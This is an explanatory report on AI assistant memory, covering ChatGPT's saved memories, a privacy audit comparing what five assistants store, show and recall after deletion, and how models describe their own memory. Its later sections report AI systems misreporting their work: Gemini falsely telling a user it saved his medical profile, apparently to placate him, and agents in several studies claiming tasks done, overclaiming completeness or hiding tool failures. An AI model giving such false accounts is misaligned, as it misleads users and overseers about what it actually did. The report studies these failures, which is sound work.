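
The researchers conclude that ChatGPT favors lasting goals over passing moods, because the shares for desires and intentions add up to nearly 90% of the psychological entries. An entry can count as both, so the share that contains either could be as low as 73%, which is still well above the share for emotions. The pattern also fits OpenAI's policy of saving details that will be useful later.

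### How closely the entries follow the user's words

The study's summary says that 84% of memories are "directly grounded in user context". This sounds like a count of accurate entries, but it is an average of word overlap:

overlap = (words in the entry that also appear in the user's text) ÷ (words in the entry)

One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Only one of the entry's three words, "Nirvana", appears in the message, so the overlap is about 33%. The 84% average comes from comparing entries with a much larger body of text, including the user's earlier memories; the average was 47% against the latest message alone. Earlier memories are full of phrases like "User likes", so including them could raise this entry's overlap to 100% without any new evidence that the person likes Nirvana.

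A better guide is the study's other test, in which GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from what the user had said:

| Judgment | Share of entries | What the user wrote | What ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | A request for questions to ask at a job interview | The user is preparing for the interview |
| Logically inferred | 14% | A request for cheap meals that give more energy | The user wants more energy through a better diet |
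| Weakly supported | 5% | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana." |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | A request for a cover letter, with a file attached | The user's name |

The percentages are based on each person's full history. The interview and cover letter examples come from a harsher version of the test, in which the model was given only the latest message.

About 185 entries fell into the bottom two groups, and the published examples suggest several explanations. The name in the cover letter case probably came from the attached file, which the judging model couldn't access. The Nirvana entry is a small inference and would be wrong if the person was choosing music for somebody else's party. In another case, a user asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, perhaps a fictional character, and ChatGPT saved that the person was now a creative director for a sustainable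 fashion brand. The request didn't mention fashion, so ChatGPT had presumably saved its own suggestion.

None of these examples is a wild invention about the user's life, but the paper prints only a few and doesn't report how many of the 185 came from files or how many were wrong.

### OpenAI's two descriptions

OpenAI's help pages give conflicting accounts of whether ChatGPT saves memories only when asked. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". *Memory in ChatGPT* also includes details "that ChatGPT saves as useful context when that behavior is available".

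The shorter definition fits only about 4% of the entries in the donated records. It is also misleading about how long information lasts. According to the same article, ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while details it picks up from past chats can change over time. A passing remark can become a saved memory and be kept just as long, but a reader relying on the shorter definition would reasonably conclude that ChatGPT only keeps things indefinitely if they asked it to remember them.

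For ordinary details, the documentation is at fault. ChatGPT was doing what OpenAI had announced in 2024, when it told users that the assistant could pick up details by itself. In January 2026, a single answer in OpenAI's memory FAQ first described saved memories as details "you've directly told ChatGPT to remember", then said ChatGPT might save useful information "without you needing to ask".

ChatGPT's handling of sensitive details, however, fell short of what OpenAI had described. According to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering information such as health details unless users explicitly asked. The January 2026 FAQ contains a similar statement.

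*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* doesn't report how many of the sensitive entries followed a request, but its totals give a rough minimum for how many did not. About 140 entries (7%) contained special-category data, and the keyword search found only 84 requests on any subject. Even if all 84 had concerned something sensitive, around 60 sensitive entries would have been saved without a request. Labeling errors make this number uncertain. OpenAI had described training ChatGPT to avoid such entries, but did not guarantee that it would. Its current help article only warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

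### Control and continuity

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* argues that unprompted saving shifts control from the user to the system, and it proposes a tool to warn users about sensitive entries. One reply is that people want an assistant to know them without having to tell it what to save. Someone who has explained a long project once, for example, doesn't want to end every message with "remember this".

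This reply has good support. Participants interviewed by Zhang and colleagues liked not having to re-enter background information for a large assignment. All 14 adolescents interviewed for *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) wanted the chatbot to store past conversations in some form, although the researchers recommended storing nothing unless the user pressed "Save". Most of what ChatGPT saves is also harmless. Garimella classed about 65% of entries as mundane, such as a note that the user is building an app with a particular programming tool.

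In the donated records, only 25 people made a detected request to save a memory. If ChatGPT had saved memories only on request, the other 40 people with memories would have had none. But this doesn't show that they wanted the memories they got. They may have seen no need to ask because saving was automatic, or they may not have known that ChatGPT was saving anything.

Interviews suggest that many people don't know what ChatGPT has kept. In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. The participants still saw memory as good for building a relationship. One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Leaving memory on is hard to treat as agreement to each entry when the person has never seen them.

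Users who want continuity do not necessarily want the assistant to choose what to keep. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents in which 146 people had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it. Some had not thought about storage when they shared the information, and some were distressed, short of sleep or drunk at the time. The researchers give the example of a user who is happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech but not that they are looking for another job. Both facts could be useful later, so usefulness alone is a poor test of what to save.

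This study recruited only people who already had such a regret, so it can't show how common the regret is. The researchers also tested a prototype with 15 people. It let them choose in advance which of 15 kinds of information to keep out of memory, and they found this more usable than removing information afterwards. Four of them kept out all 15 kinds. But every box was ticked at the start, so some of this caution may reflect the default, much as leaving memory on does in ChatGPT.

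Users disagree about whether a chatbot should remember emotional conversations, so no automatic rule would suit all of them. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), one user didn't want to hear again about negative feelings they had vented, while another wanted the chatbot to keep everything because real relationships include bad times too.

The case for user control is strongest where an unwanted entry can do harm. Garimella found one entry containing a student's database username and password, which the student had typed to get help with homework. About 6% of entries identified other people, including children, spouses and coworkers, who had no say in the user's memory settings. Even a bland entry can do harm. *Remembered as Brief* found that a stored preference, such as a note that the user likes short, simple answers, can lead a model to leave out information that matters for a decision,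 without mentioning the omission.

Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues wanted to decide on each memory before ChatGPT added it. The researchers warn that more choices also mean more effort and fatigue, but the effort looks modest for saved memories. The 65 people in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* had an average of about 32 entries each, built up over less than two years. If ChatGPT had asked them to confirm each entry, most would have seen a question once or twice a month, though heavy users would have seen many more.

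Overall, the evidence supports automatically saving project details and everyday preferences, as long as people know it is happening. There is much less support for automatically saving secrets, health details or facts about other people. None of these studies measures how many users would choose automatic saving if ChatGPT asked them at the start.

### The limits of the 96% figure

The donated records contain ChatGPT's "bio" entries but not the insights it began drawing from past chats in April 2025. The study therefore leaves out some of what ChatGPT remembered without a request, even during the period it covers.

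OpenAI's synthesized memory, introduced in June 2026, is less like what the study measured. A sentence in the profile may not come from a single message, so there is no obvious way to calculate what share of the profile users asked for. Users would also find it harder to approve each entry, because the text keeps changing.

Researchers may be unable to repeat the study on the new system because, as far as Zaman and Hoque know, the data users can export from ChatGPT no longer includes memory entries.

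## What users can see, compared with what is stored

Researchers can test an assistant's memory even without data exports. Jarin and colleagues tested five assistants in FORGETMENOT, published in November 2026, which they believe is the first systematic privacy audit of memory across commercial products. They compared memory pages with what the assistants could recall. They also tested deletion, and some assistants could still recall personal details two days after the researchers used the deletion controls.

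### How the audit worked

The two invented people each had 83 attributes in 11 categories, from diet and favorite hobbies to credit score, immigration status, drug use and experience of domestic violence. A language model generated the rare values, such as an illness uncommon at the person's age.

A model then wrote about 13 chats for each person, with 10 to 14 turns per chat. The person asks for help with something ordinary, such as negotiating a lease or drafting an email, and the details come up along the way. The person never asks the assistant to remember anything. The researchers added typos and unfinished sentences to some messages.

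A program typed the chats into the websites of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Replika, a companion chatbot. The team used free accounts and left most settings at their defaults. They considered four other assistants but left them out. Mistral's free plan allowed only about 25 messages a day, Grok's bot detection blocked the program, and Meta AI and Perplexity, according to the paper, dropped their memory features during the study. Because of usage limits, about 400 hours of testing took all of June and July 2026. The full dataset contains about 3,800 conversations.

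The team questioned each assistant under three memory settings:

- **Everything kept:** they deleted nothing.
- **Chat history deleted:** they deleted the past chats but left saved memories alone, to find out what the assistant held outside the transcripts.
- **Everything deleted:** they deleted the chats and the saved memories, then waited 48 hours before asking.

To measure what was stored, they used the accounts where only the chat history had been deleted. They read the memory page, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about the 83 attributes one by one. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared at least once, either on the page or in the assistant's answer to a direct question.

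"Stored" here means what an assistant displays or can recall, not everything the company keeps. For example, Christakis (2026) notes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* that safety scores may persist for seven years, and no question to a chatbot would reveal them.

The count of stored attributes may also be too low, because it excludes any that an assistant disclosed only in response to manipulative prompts. These prompts claimed urgency or set a task that needed the detail. With everything kept, Replika disclosed no health attributes when asked directly, but disclosed them every time a task called for them.

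### How much the memory pages covered

The memory pages are easiest to compare by their coverage, the share of stored attributes that a user could see:

coverage = attributes shown ÷ attributes stored

After the ordinary chats, ChatGPT had stored 67 of the 83 attributes and displayed 33 of them (49%). It listed 26 attributes when the researchers asked in general terms what it remembered, and gave 59 when they asked about each attribute separately.

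Some counts for the other assistants have to be calculated from percentages. Copilot stored 39.8% of the 83 attributes, or 33. The paper's table leaves Replika's total blank but gives an average of 48.9% for the five assistants, so Replika must have stored about 59%, or 49 attributes.

| Assistant | Stored | Shown on the memory page | Listed in answer to a general question | Given when asked one by one | Coverage |
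|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 26 | 59 | 49% |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 35 | 40 | 65% |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 15 | 29 | 0% |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 14 | 25 | 0% |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 5 | 21 | 81% |

Claude had the best coverage and stored the fewest attributes. Its page and its one-by-one answers each revealed 21 attributes, so the paper reports no gap between them. But Claude stored 26 attributes in all, and its page omitted five that appeared only in its answers. ChatGPT's page omitted 34 stored attributes.

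Gemini's zero may mean that the test accounts had no working memory page, since the option to manage memories was unavailable when the researchers later tried it. Google lets users review their past prompts on a separate activity page, but the researchers had already deleted the prompts. A user in the same position would have had nothing to review, even though Gemini could still produce 25 personal details on request.

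Copilot had a page that could display memories. It showed 33 of the 54 stored attributes after the researchers pasted in text containing phrases like "remember this", but none after the ordinary chats. Perhaps the page listed only what Copilot had formally saved as a memory, and Copilot was drawing on something else for the rest.

### Asking the assistant instead

A user who doesn't trust the page might ask the assistant what it remembers, but this general question worked badly in the audit. ChatGPT and Claude listed fewer attributes than their pages showed, and Claude named only 5 of its 26. Most answers were limited to basic facts such as age and household, though Replika's also included health, money and painful events.

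All five assistants revealed more in response to one-by-one questions than to the general question. This fits OpenAI's announcement of its new memory system, which says the summary page shows "the highlights" and suggests chatting with the model about a particular area to learn more. But the user has to know which area to ask about, and someone who has forgotten mentioning a bankruptcy eight months ago has no reason to ask whether ChatGPT remembers it.

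Even a precise question can fail to get the right answer. ChatGPT gave 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) correctly at least once, but only 35% of its individual answers contained the right value. Each attribute had several chances to appear because the researchers ran every experiment three times with each invented person. A user who asks once and is told "I don't have that" therefore learns very little about whether the information is stored.

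### What the "20%" gap means

The memory pages showed much less than four-fifths of what the assistants stored. The paper's summary suggests a smaller gap, because it describes visible memory as revealing around 20% less than is stored.

The figure of 21 percentage points is based on all 83 attributes, including those that an assistant never stored. The researchers subtracted the number of attributes on the page from the number given in one-by-one answers. The differences were 26 for ChatGPT, 8 for Replika, 29 for Copilot, 25 for Gemini and 0 for Claude, which average 17.6, or 21% of 83.

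One-by-one answers also fell short of the stored total. Measured against that total, the average gap is 28 percentage points. Across the five assistants, the pages displayed 86 of the 203 attributes counted as stored (42%), so more than half were not visible to users.

Pasted text with certain phrases can make an assistant save details the user never meant to keep. The paper's other headline percentages also need careful reading. The paper puts the extra storage for Copilot at 25%, but the number of attributes rose from 33 to 54, an increase of nearly two-thirds.

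### Sensitive details

After the ordinary chats, ChatGPT had stored every attribute about finances, personal history, life events, sensitive events, preferences and harmful behavior, and 91% of those about health. Claude stored far fewer attributes overall but kept all the financial ones, including a credit score and a bank account.

The pages left out some of the most sensitive material. For example, ChatGPT disclosed one invented person's drug use in its answers, but the page did not mention it. No page showed a Social Security, passport or phone number after the ordinary chats. Many of these numbers were probably missing because the assistant had not stored them. Claude stored no identifiers from these chats.

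Stored details can also reach other people. In the email test described earlier, Gemini put 59 of the 83 attributes into messages to outside recipients at least once.

### Recall after deletion

Post-deletion recall is when an assistant produces a user's information after the user has deleted it with the controls provided. To test for it, Jarin and colleagues deleted all the chats, then used the option to delete saved memories in products that had one. After 48 hours, they asked the same questions again.

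The paper reports the results as the share of answers that contained the correct value, so they can't be compared directly with the counts of stored attributes above.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, one-by-one questions | Ordinary chats, manipulative prompts | Pasted text, one-by-one questions | Pasted text, manipulative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
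| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% |

Gemini had the only 0% result, and it disclosed details under the other three conditions. The chatbots often disclosed more in response to plain questions than to manipulative ones. ChatGPT disclosed roughly three times as much or more, so recovering the "deleted" information took no special skill.

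ChatGPT still recalled one invented person's ulcerative colitis and details about coming out, estrangement from parents, an H-1B work visa and drug use. Copilot produced names, a diet, a relocation and a promotion. Replika, a companion chatbot, correctly answered about 69% of the mental health questions after ordinary chats and all of them after pasted text.

Life events were the easiest category to recover after ordinary chats, averaging 20% across the assistants. Location and sensitive events followed at 17.5% each. Identifiers were recovered less often, but the assistants had recalled fewer of them to begin with.

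### What deleting saved memories changed

The team had already put the one-by-one questions to each assistant with only its chat history deleted. Comparing those answers with the ones above gives some idea of what the final deletion achieved:

| Assistant | Ordinary chats: before | Ordinary chats: after | Pasted text: before | Pasted text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
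| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

(The "before" figures for Replika come from the paper's averages, because its row is blank here too.)

Copilot's "delete all" button may work well on the memories a user can see on its memory page and hardly at all on the rest, which would explain its seemingly contradictory results. After the ordinary chats, the page was empty, and using the button barely changed what Copilot could recall. After the pasted text, the page listed 33 attributes, and the button removed nearly everything Copilot could recall. The paper doesn't offer this explanation, and something else may have differed between the two runs.

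Jarin and colleagues use the term "internal memory" for information that users cannot reach through the deletion controls. The Copilot evidence suggests that when the memory page omits stored information, the delete button can fail to remove it.

Gemini's results suggest the opposite. Its page was also empty, and the option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers repeated the steps for deleting chat history. Recall still fell from 10.3% to zero. Unless this was chance, either the second round of deletion removed something the first had missed or Google's systems needed more time. In that case, some of what the audit counted as Gemini's hidden memory may have been old chats that had not yet been deleted.

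### Why a deleted detail can come back

As in the epilepsy example, a fact can survive deletion in another copy. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three products. A user asks ChatGPT to forget a fact, but it reappears in the next exchange. A Copilot user removes a fact from saved memories and asks Copilot to forget it. Copilot agrees but later mentions the fact, because it is still in the chat history. In Gemini, a user deletes the messages that mention Paris, but the remaining replies still reveal where the user lives.

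The Gemini case is the hardest to guard against, because the surviving text never mentions Paris. Ohrimenko defines the set of messages that might carry information from a message *m* as

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′), for every reply *m*′ written with *m* in the context window

The definition applies to each *m*′ in turn, so the set keeps growing. Suppose a user says they live in Paris, and the assistant suggests a run along the Seine. A week later, the assistant writes a training plan with that suggestion in its context window, but not the original message. The plan also belongs to the set, and deleting the sentence about Paris doesn't change the plan.

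These are single examples, and in each the user deleted only part of the record. The audit deleted whole chat histories, which should have removed every such reply. If an assistant could still recall something, the information must have been stored elsewhere, such as in a synthesized memory the assistant had already written from those chats, or in chats the user could no longer see but the company had not yet erased.

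### How far the results can be trusted

The 48-hour wait is the biggest weakness in the deletion test. The researchers chose it to allow for delays that the companies acknowledge, but OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* allows up to 30 days for permanent deletion. So the audit can't distinguish slow deletion from a failure to delete, and recall after two days doesn't prove that ChatGPT keeps the information for good. Two days of continued recall is still a problem for someone who shares an account, or who deleted a diagnosis because a relative was coming to stay.

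ChatGPT was also changing while the researchers tested it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that the new memory system began reaching paying users in the United States on June 4, with free accounts to follow "over the next few weeks", so the test accounts could have switched systems partway through. On June 12, OpenAI announced "Delete and turn off memory", a control that deletes the memories shown in the new summary. The researchers describe using the "delete all" option for the older list of saved memories. If an account had already switched, that option may have left the new profile in place, and some of ChatGPT's 26.7% could come from memory the researchers never deleted.

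That would make the result less damning for OpenAI's deletion system but not much better for users, because the researchers might have used the wrong control even after reading the official instructions.

OpenAI also changed the models behind ChatGPT. It updated its most-used model on June 24, and on July 6 it replaced the fallback model that answers once a user reaches a usage limit. The new fallback had shown "stronger personalization" in testing. If researchers repeatedly reached usage limits, their study's answers could have come from several models, so it is risky to compare a ChatGPT figure from early June with one from late July.

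Lucky guesses are a smaller concern. An assistant could guess blood type or marital status, even in an otherwise rare profile, because each has only a few possible values, and the paper reports no comparison with fresh accounts that had been told nothing. But ChatGPT never produced gender after the ordinary chats, although it is one of the easiest attributes to guess, and no assistant would guess ulcerative colitis or an H-1B approval by chance.

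Guesses and grading errors matter most for the smallest numbers. A language model graded the answers, and in a check it matched human labels on 99% of 500 responses. Claude's 0.6% after ordinary chats would be about three answers out of 498, fewer than the grader might get wrong, so it is weak evidence that Claude recalled anything. The 5.0% after pasted text is harder to explain by guesses or grading errors.

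The questioning may have pushed some rates up. When an assistant recalls a detail in a test chat, that detail becomes part of a new transcript, where the assistant could find it again in the next round. The paper doesn't mention deleting the test chats between rounds. Leftover test chats can't explain the first time a detail came back, but they could cause one slip to be followed by two more in later rounds.

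Ramesh warns that a low rate doesn't prove that deletion worked, either. This matters most for Gemini's 0%, because Gemini refused 27.5% of the manipulative prompts on privacy or safety grounds, the highest refusal rate of the five.

Finally, two invented people can't represent the users of five products. They disclosed 83 personal facts, many of them traumatic or highly private, in about 13 chats. Most people mention such things less often and over a longer period. For someone who mainly uses ChatGPT for programming, the page could cover more or less than 49% of what ChatGPT remembers. The team did not test paid accounts, which may also behave differently.

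For these reasons, the percentages are a poor basis for ranking the assistants, especially now that several of the products have changed. The evidence for a gap between what is stored and what users can see is much stronger. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each recalled dozens of details that their pages omitted, though some of Gemini's may have been recalled because deletion was slow.

The most consistent result is that asking one-by-one questions revealed more than asking the general question. This was true for every assistant, after ordinary chats and after pasted text. Model updates or a badly timed deletion could change the size of the difference, but they are unlikely to have caused it in all ten comparisons.

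In the audit, ChatGPT, Copilot and Replika could each still produce clearly personal details two days after a careful user had followed the deletion instructions. This supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that all five assistants leak. Repeating the test after 31 days, with ChatGPT's new profile also deleted, would show whether those details eventually disappear.

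## What models say about their own memory

People often learn about a chatbot's memory by asking the chatbot, as OpenAI and Google both suggest doing. A self-description is anything a model says in conversation about its own memory. The model generates it like any other text, by producing something plausible from its training and the contents of its context window. Some self-descriptions are accurate because the context window contains the right facts, while others are guesses written in the same confident tone.

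### Where the answers come from

A model picks up some ideas about its own product from training text, which stops at a certain date. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), which contains the company's standing instructions for Opus 5, gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. Claude's memory changed on August 25, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), so Opus 5 can't have learned about the new design in training. Claude Fable 5.1 can't have either, because although it came out a week after the change, its training data stops in June, according to Willison's *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026).

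Old training text can also describe designs that the company has since replaced. In September 2025, *Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025) reported a finding by Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers AI products, that Claude kept no written profile and searched old chats only when the user asked. A later guide, Syracuse University's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, describes a running summary that Claude updates after each chat. Since August 2026, Claude has used topic files. A model trained on the two earlier accounts could describe a system that no longer exists. It could also repeat the Syracuse guide's statement that Claude "doesn't save your full conversations", which is true of the summary but not of the chat history.

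To fill such gaps, companies start each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions and facts that users don't normally see. *System Prompts* explains that Anthropic uses this text to give Claude current information, such as the date. Willison once used the developer interface, where the app's system prompt doesn't apply, to ask Claude Opus 4 which model it was. It answered only that it was Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic.

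In the Opus 5 system prompt, Anthropic lists a few memory settings that Claude may mention, including "generate memory from chat history", and then states that Claude's product knowledge "ends here". If a user asks how to do something in the app, Anthropic wants Claude to say it doesn't know and link to the support site. This rule is sensible because the prompt can also fall behind the product. Syracuse lists the "generate memory from chat history" setting in its guide to the older memory.

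Anthropic publishes this core prompt, but Claude may receive additional text. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published version, its response listed further blocks that follow the core prompt, including "memory system notes" and "past-chats tools". Willison concluded that Anthropic had left out crucial portions. That is plausible, but the list comes from the model's own description of its prompt.

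Somebody has also extracted a Fable 5.1 prompt and posted it online. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares its rules on sensitive information with the previous version's. The older rule listed broad financial categories such as income, debts and credit scores. The newer one still treats a salary or a savings balance as sensitive, but it allows Claude to store a rent payment or the name of the user's bank. Claude would therefore be partly wrong if it told users either that it saves financial details or that it doesn't.

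The remaining material is specific to the user and consists of memory text that the product has inserted and results from any memory tools the model has called. A model can report this material quite well. In 2025, Willison got ChatGPT to print its summary of him by asking for the "complete and verbatim" text under four headings. The printout covered his programming, his interest in pelicans and the age of his account. It also listed him as active on "2 days in the last 1 day", so even a faithful copy of the context window can contain mistakes. When he asked ChatGPT how to opt out of the feature, it could not tell him.

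### What has to happen before "I have saved that" is true

As in the epilepsy example, a model may have access to only part of what the product has stored. With the 2025 version of Claude, the context window contained nothing from earlier chats until the model ran a search. If a model answers "I have no record of that" without searching, the answer is based only on the context window, and the earlier chat may still be stored.

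When an assistant saves something during a chat, the software that writes the entry returns a result to the context window. That result is the model's only evidence of whether the save worked, but the model can write "I have saved that" without it, because the sentence is a likely reply to "please remember this". If the software wrote nothing, the sentence is false, even if the model interpreted the request correctly.

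If a background process reads the chat an hour later, "I have saved that" can't be true yet. "I'll remember that" is a prediction, since the process may leave the detail out. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory does not retain every detail from every conversation.

An explicit request doesn't guarantee a save either. Before their main audit, Jarin and colleagues ran a small comparison with 12 personal details. In one condition, the invented user asked the assistant to remember each detail in a separate request, and in another, the user pasted a block of text containing phrases like "remember". Most of the assistants stored more from the pasted text, so some of the direct requests left no trace the researchers could find. The paper doesn't give the number of these failures or what the assistants told the user at the time.

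### Five kinds of error

A model can deny having information that is stored in its memory, as Copilot did with the birth date in the audit. Copilot may have failed to look up the date when the researchers asked directly, or its training may have made it less likely to repeat personal data. In the second case, "I won't repeat that here" would have been a true answer. A false denial is worse for the user, who may stop looking for the entry to delete.

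A model can also claim to have forgotten something that the product still stores. Copilot did this in the case described earlier, when the fact was still in the chat history. When xAI's assistant Grok gained memory, users could tell it to "Forget" chats it had referred to, but this did not delete the chats from their history, according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025). A reply from Grok that it had forgotten a chat would therefore have misled users who wanted that chat deleted.

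Another error is to present a partial list as complete. Anthropic's tool for importing memories from another assistant into Claude is a prompt that the user pastes into the old assistant. Willison (2026) reproduced the prompt in March. It contains instructions to list every stored memory and then "confirm whether that is the complete set or if any remain".

The old assistant may have no way to tell whether its list of memories is complete. The model can check the list only against what is in its context window, which may hold only part of what is stored. If so, the model can copy out every memory it sees and still be wrong when it says "that is the complete set." A user who trusts the answer might close the old account and lose whatever was missing, or delete each item on the list and believe that nothing is left.

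In the audit, every assistant gave a partial list when the researchers asked what it remembered. The paper doesn't report how many of these lists were wrongly presented as complete.

A model can invent an explanation for something it did, but this is hard to prove in any one case because the explanation can be partly right. When Willison asked ChatGPT why it had added the Half Moon Bay sign to the picture of his dog, it replied that the sign was meant to match the gravel, plants and mural in his photo, and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. ChatGPT presented both reasons with equal confidence. The second fits the summary in the context window, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the first.

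Finally, a model can claim a save that never happened. The best-known example involves a man's medical information.

### The Gemini medical profile

In February 2026 the technology news site The Register reported on a retired software quality assurance engineer who had set up a medical profile in Google's Gemini. He has complex post-traumatic stress disorder and is legally blind. When he asked Gemini 3 Flash whether it had stored his medical information for future use, it replied that it had. Digital Watch's *Google’s Gemini admitted lying to placate a user* summarizes the report.

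When he challenged this, Gemini said it had made up the answer to "placate" him. It attributed the answer to a weighting mechanism that favored agreeing with users over telling them the truth. AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

The man reported the exchange through Google's AI Vulnerability Rewards Program, which pays people who find security flaws. Google replied that misleading responses of this kind, including hallucinations and sycophancy, do not qualify as technical vulnerabilities under the program. It told him to use the product feedback channels.

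This reply followed Google's published rules. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google had excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues from the start. Google was therefore deciding which department should handle the complaint, and its reply doesn't show that it considered the answer harmless. But Google also didn't tell the man whether Gemini had saved his medical profile, which is the urgent question for someone who relies on one.

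Headlines about the case described Gemini as admitting that it had lied. The admission is weak evidence that it had, because Gemini generated it in the same way as the original answer. By then the context window contained the first claim and the man's objection, and an apology that gives a motive is a likely continuation of that conversation, whatever caused the first answer. Gemini had access to its earlier messages, but a chatbot cannot inspect its own internal weightings during a chat. Descriptions of sycophancy are common in writing about AI, so Gemini could have given sycophancy as its motive without observing anything.

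If Gemini does tend to please users, its confession may be unreliable too, because a man who suspects a chatbot of lying to him may be pleased to hear it agree. Sycophancy could have produced the original claim, the confession, or both.

*DecepEval* (2026), a set of tests for deception in AI agents, defines deception as "goal-directed behavior" in which an agent misrepresents the situation in pursuit of its objectives. The agent's statement must conflict with either the information available to it or the real state of its environment. If Google's systems held no saved profile, there was such a conflict in the Gemini case, but the word "placate" can't establish that Gemini misrepresented the situation in pursuit of a goal.

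Records of the software's actions would settle much more. They would need to show whether Gemini issued a save request, what the storage system returned, and whether an entry existed afterwards:

| What the records show | What this means for "I have saved that" |
|---|---|
| No save request and no entry | False: Gemini reported something it never attempted |
| A save request, an error message and no entry | False, even though the context window contained the error |
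| A save request, no result and no entry | False, and Gemini had no confirmation to rely on |
| A save request and a confirmed write, but no entry now | True at the time: something removed the entry later |
| No save request, but a background process wrote an entry afterwards | False when Gemini wrote it, though the information did reach memory |

Google may have some of these records, since it now lists interaction logs and "model thinking steps" among the data it collects from Gemini. Digital Watch doesn't mention any logs or any check of the man's saved information. The claim that nothing was saved may therefore be based partly on Gemini's second answer, which is no more reliable than its first.

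The word "saved" is also ambiguous. Even without a separate memory entry, the medical profile could have remained in the man's chat history. Google warns on its current privacy pages that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize replies. So "No, I haven't saved it" could mislead him too. An accurate answer would cover whether the profile was in his saved information, whether the chat was still in his history, and whether later chats could draw on it.

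This is one person's experience, known mainly through press coverage. It shows that Gemini can make a false or unsupported claim about memory, but not how often that happens.

### How often agents claim work they didn't do

No study appears to have measured how often consumer chatbots wrongly claim to have saved or deleted a memory, or how often they misstate a company's privacy practices. The closest evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and then report what they did.

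*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations involving eight families of models. The agents handled requests such as refunds and flight changes, and a database recorded whether each change had happened. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 36% of those failures, the agent told the customer that the job was done. That share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers.

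Most of the conversations succeeded, so the chance that any given "done" was false was much lower. There were 616 false claims and 8,146 successes. If every successful conversation also ended with a claim of completion, about 7% of all such claims were false. With a rate that low, users could get into the habit of believing the agent, which would matter if a false claim concerned a drug allergy.

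Qwen's written reasoning often included arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. So even if Google has Gemini's thinking steps, they could contain a plausible explanation for the false answer rather than its actual cause.

The rate was much lower in technical support tasks for phone customers, where agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. In those tasks, a simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have kept the agents' claims accurate. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one type of task and 15 false claims.

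Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models folders of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The tools worked, and all the files fit within the models' context windows. The researchers then compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had read a single line found only in that file.

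The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They disclosed the gap in only a fifth of those incomplete reviews. In 52.8% they explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in 27.5% they simply left the gap out. Claude Opus 5 never simply left a gap out, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews. Grok 4.6 made that false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews and left the gap out in 66%.

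Each agent had a record of its actions in its context window and could have checked which files it had never opened. A chatbot may therefore not tell the user that a memory failed to save, even if it receives a "save failed" message.

The researchers defined overclaiming without reference to intent, which works well for memory too. An engineer could check whether Gemini's claim matched the record, but people outside Google probably can't determine whether it meant to placate anyone.

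Models behave similarly when their tools fail. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically hid the problem by guessing results, using a different source or fabricating a file. Instructions not to do this reduced the behavior only a little.

These rates don't apply directly to chatbot memory. Saving "User is vegetarian" takes one short request, while reviewing a folder takes many steps and gives an agent more chances to skip some. Developers may also have trained their chatbots specifically to use the memory tool. But the studies found the same kind of false report across companies and tasks, so the Gemini case is unlikely to be an isolated event. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the misbehavior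 found.

### What developers tell models to say

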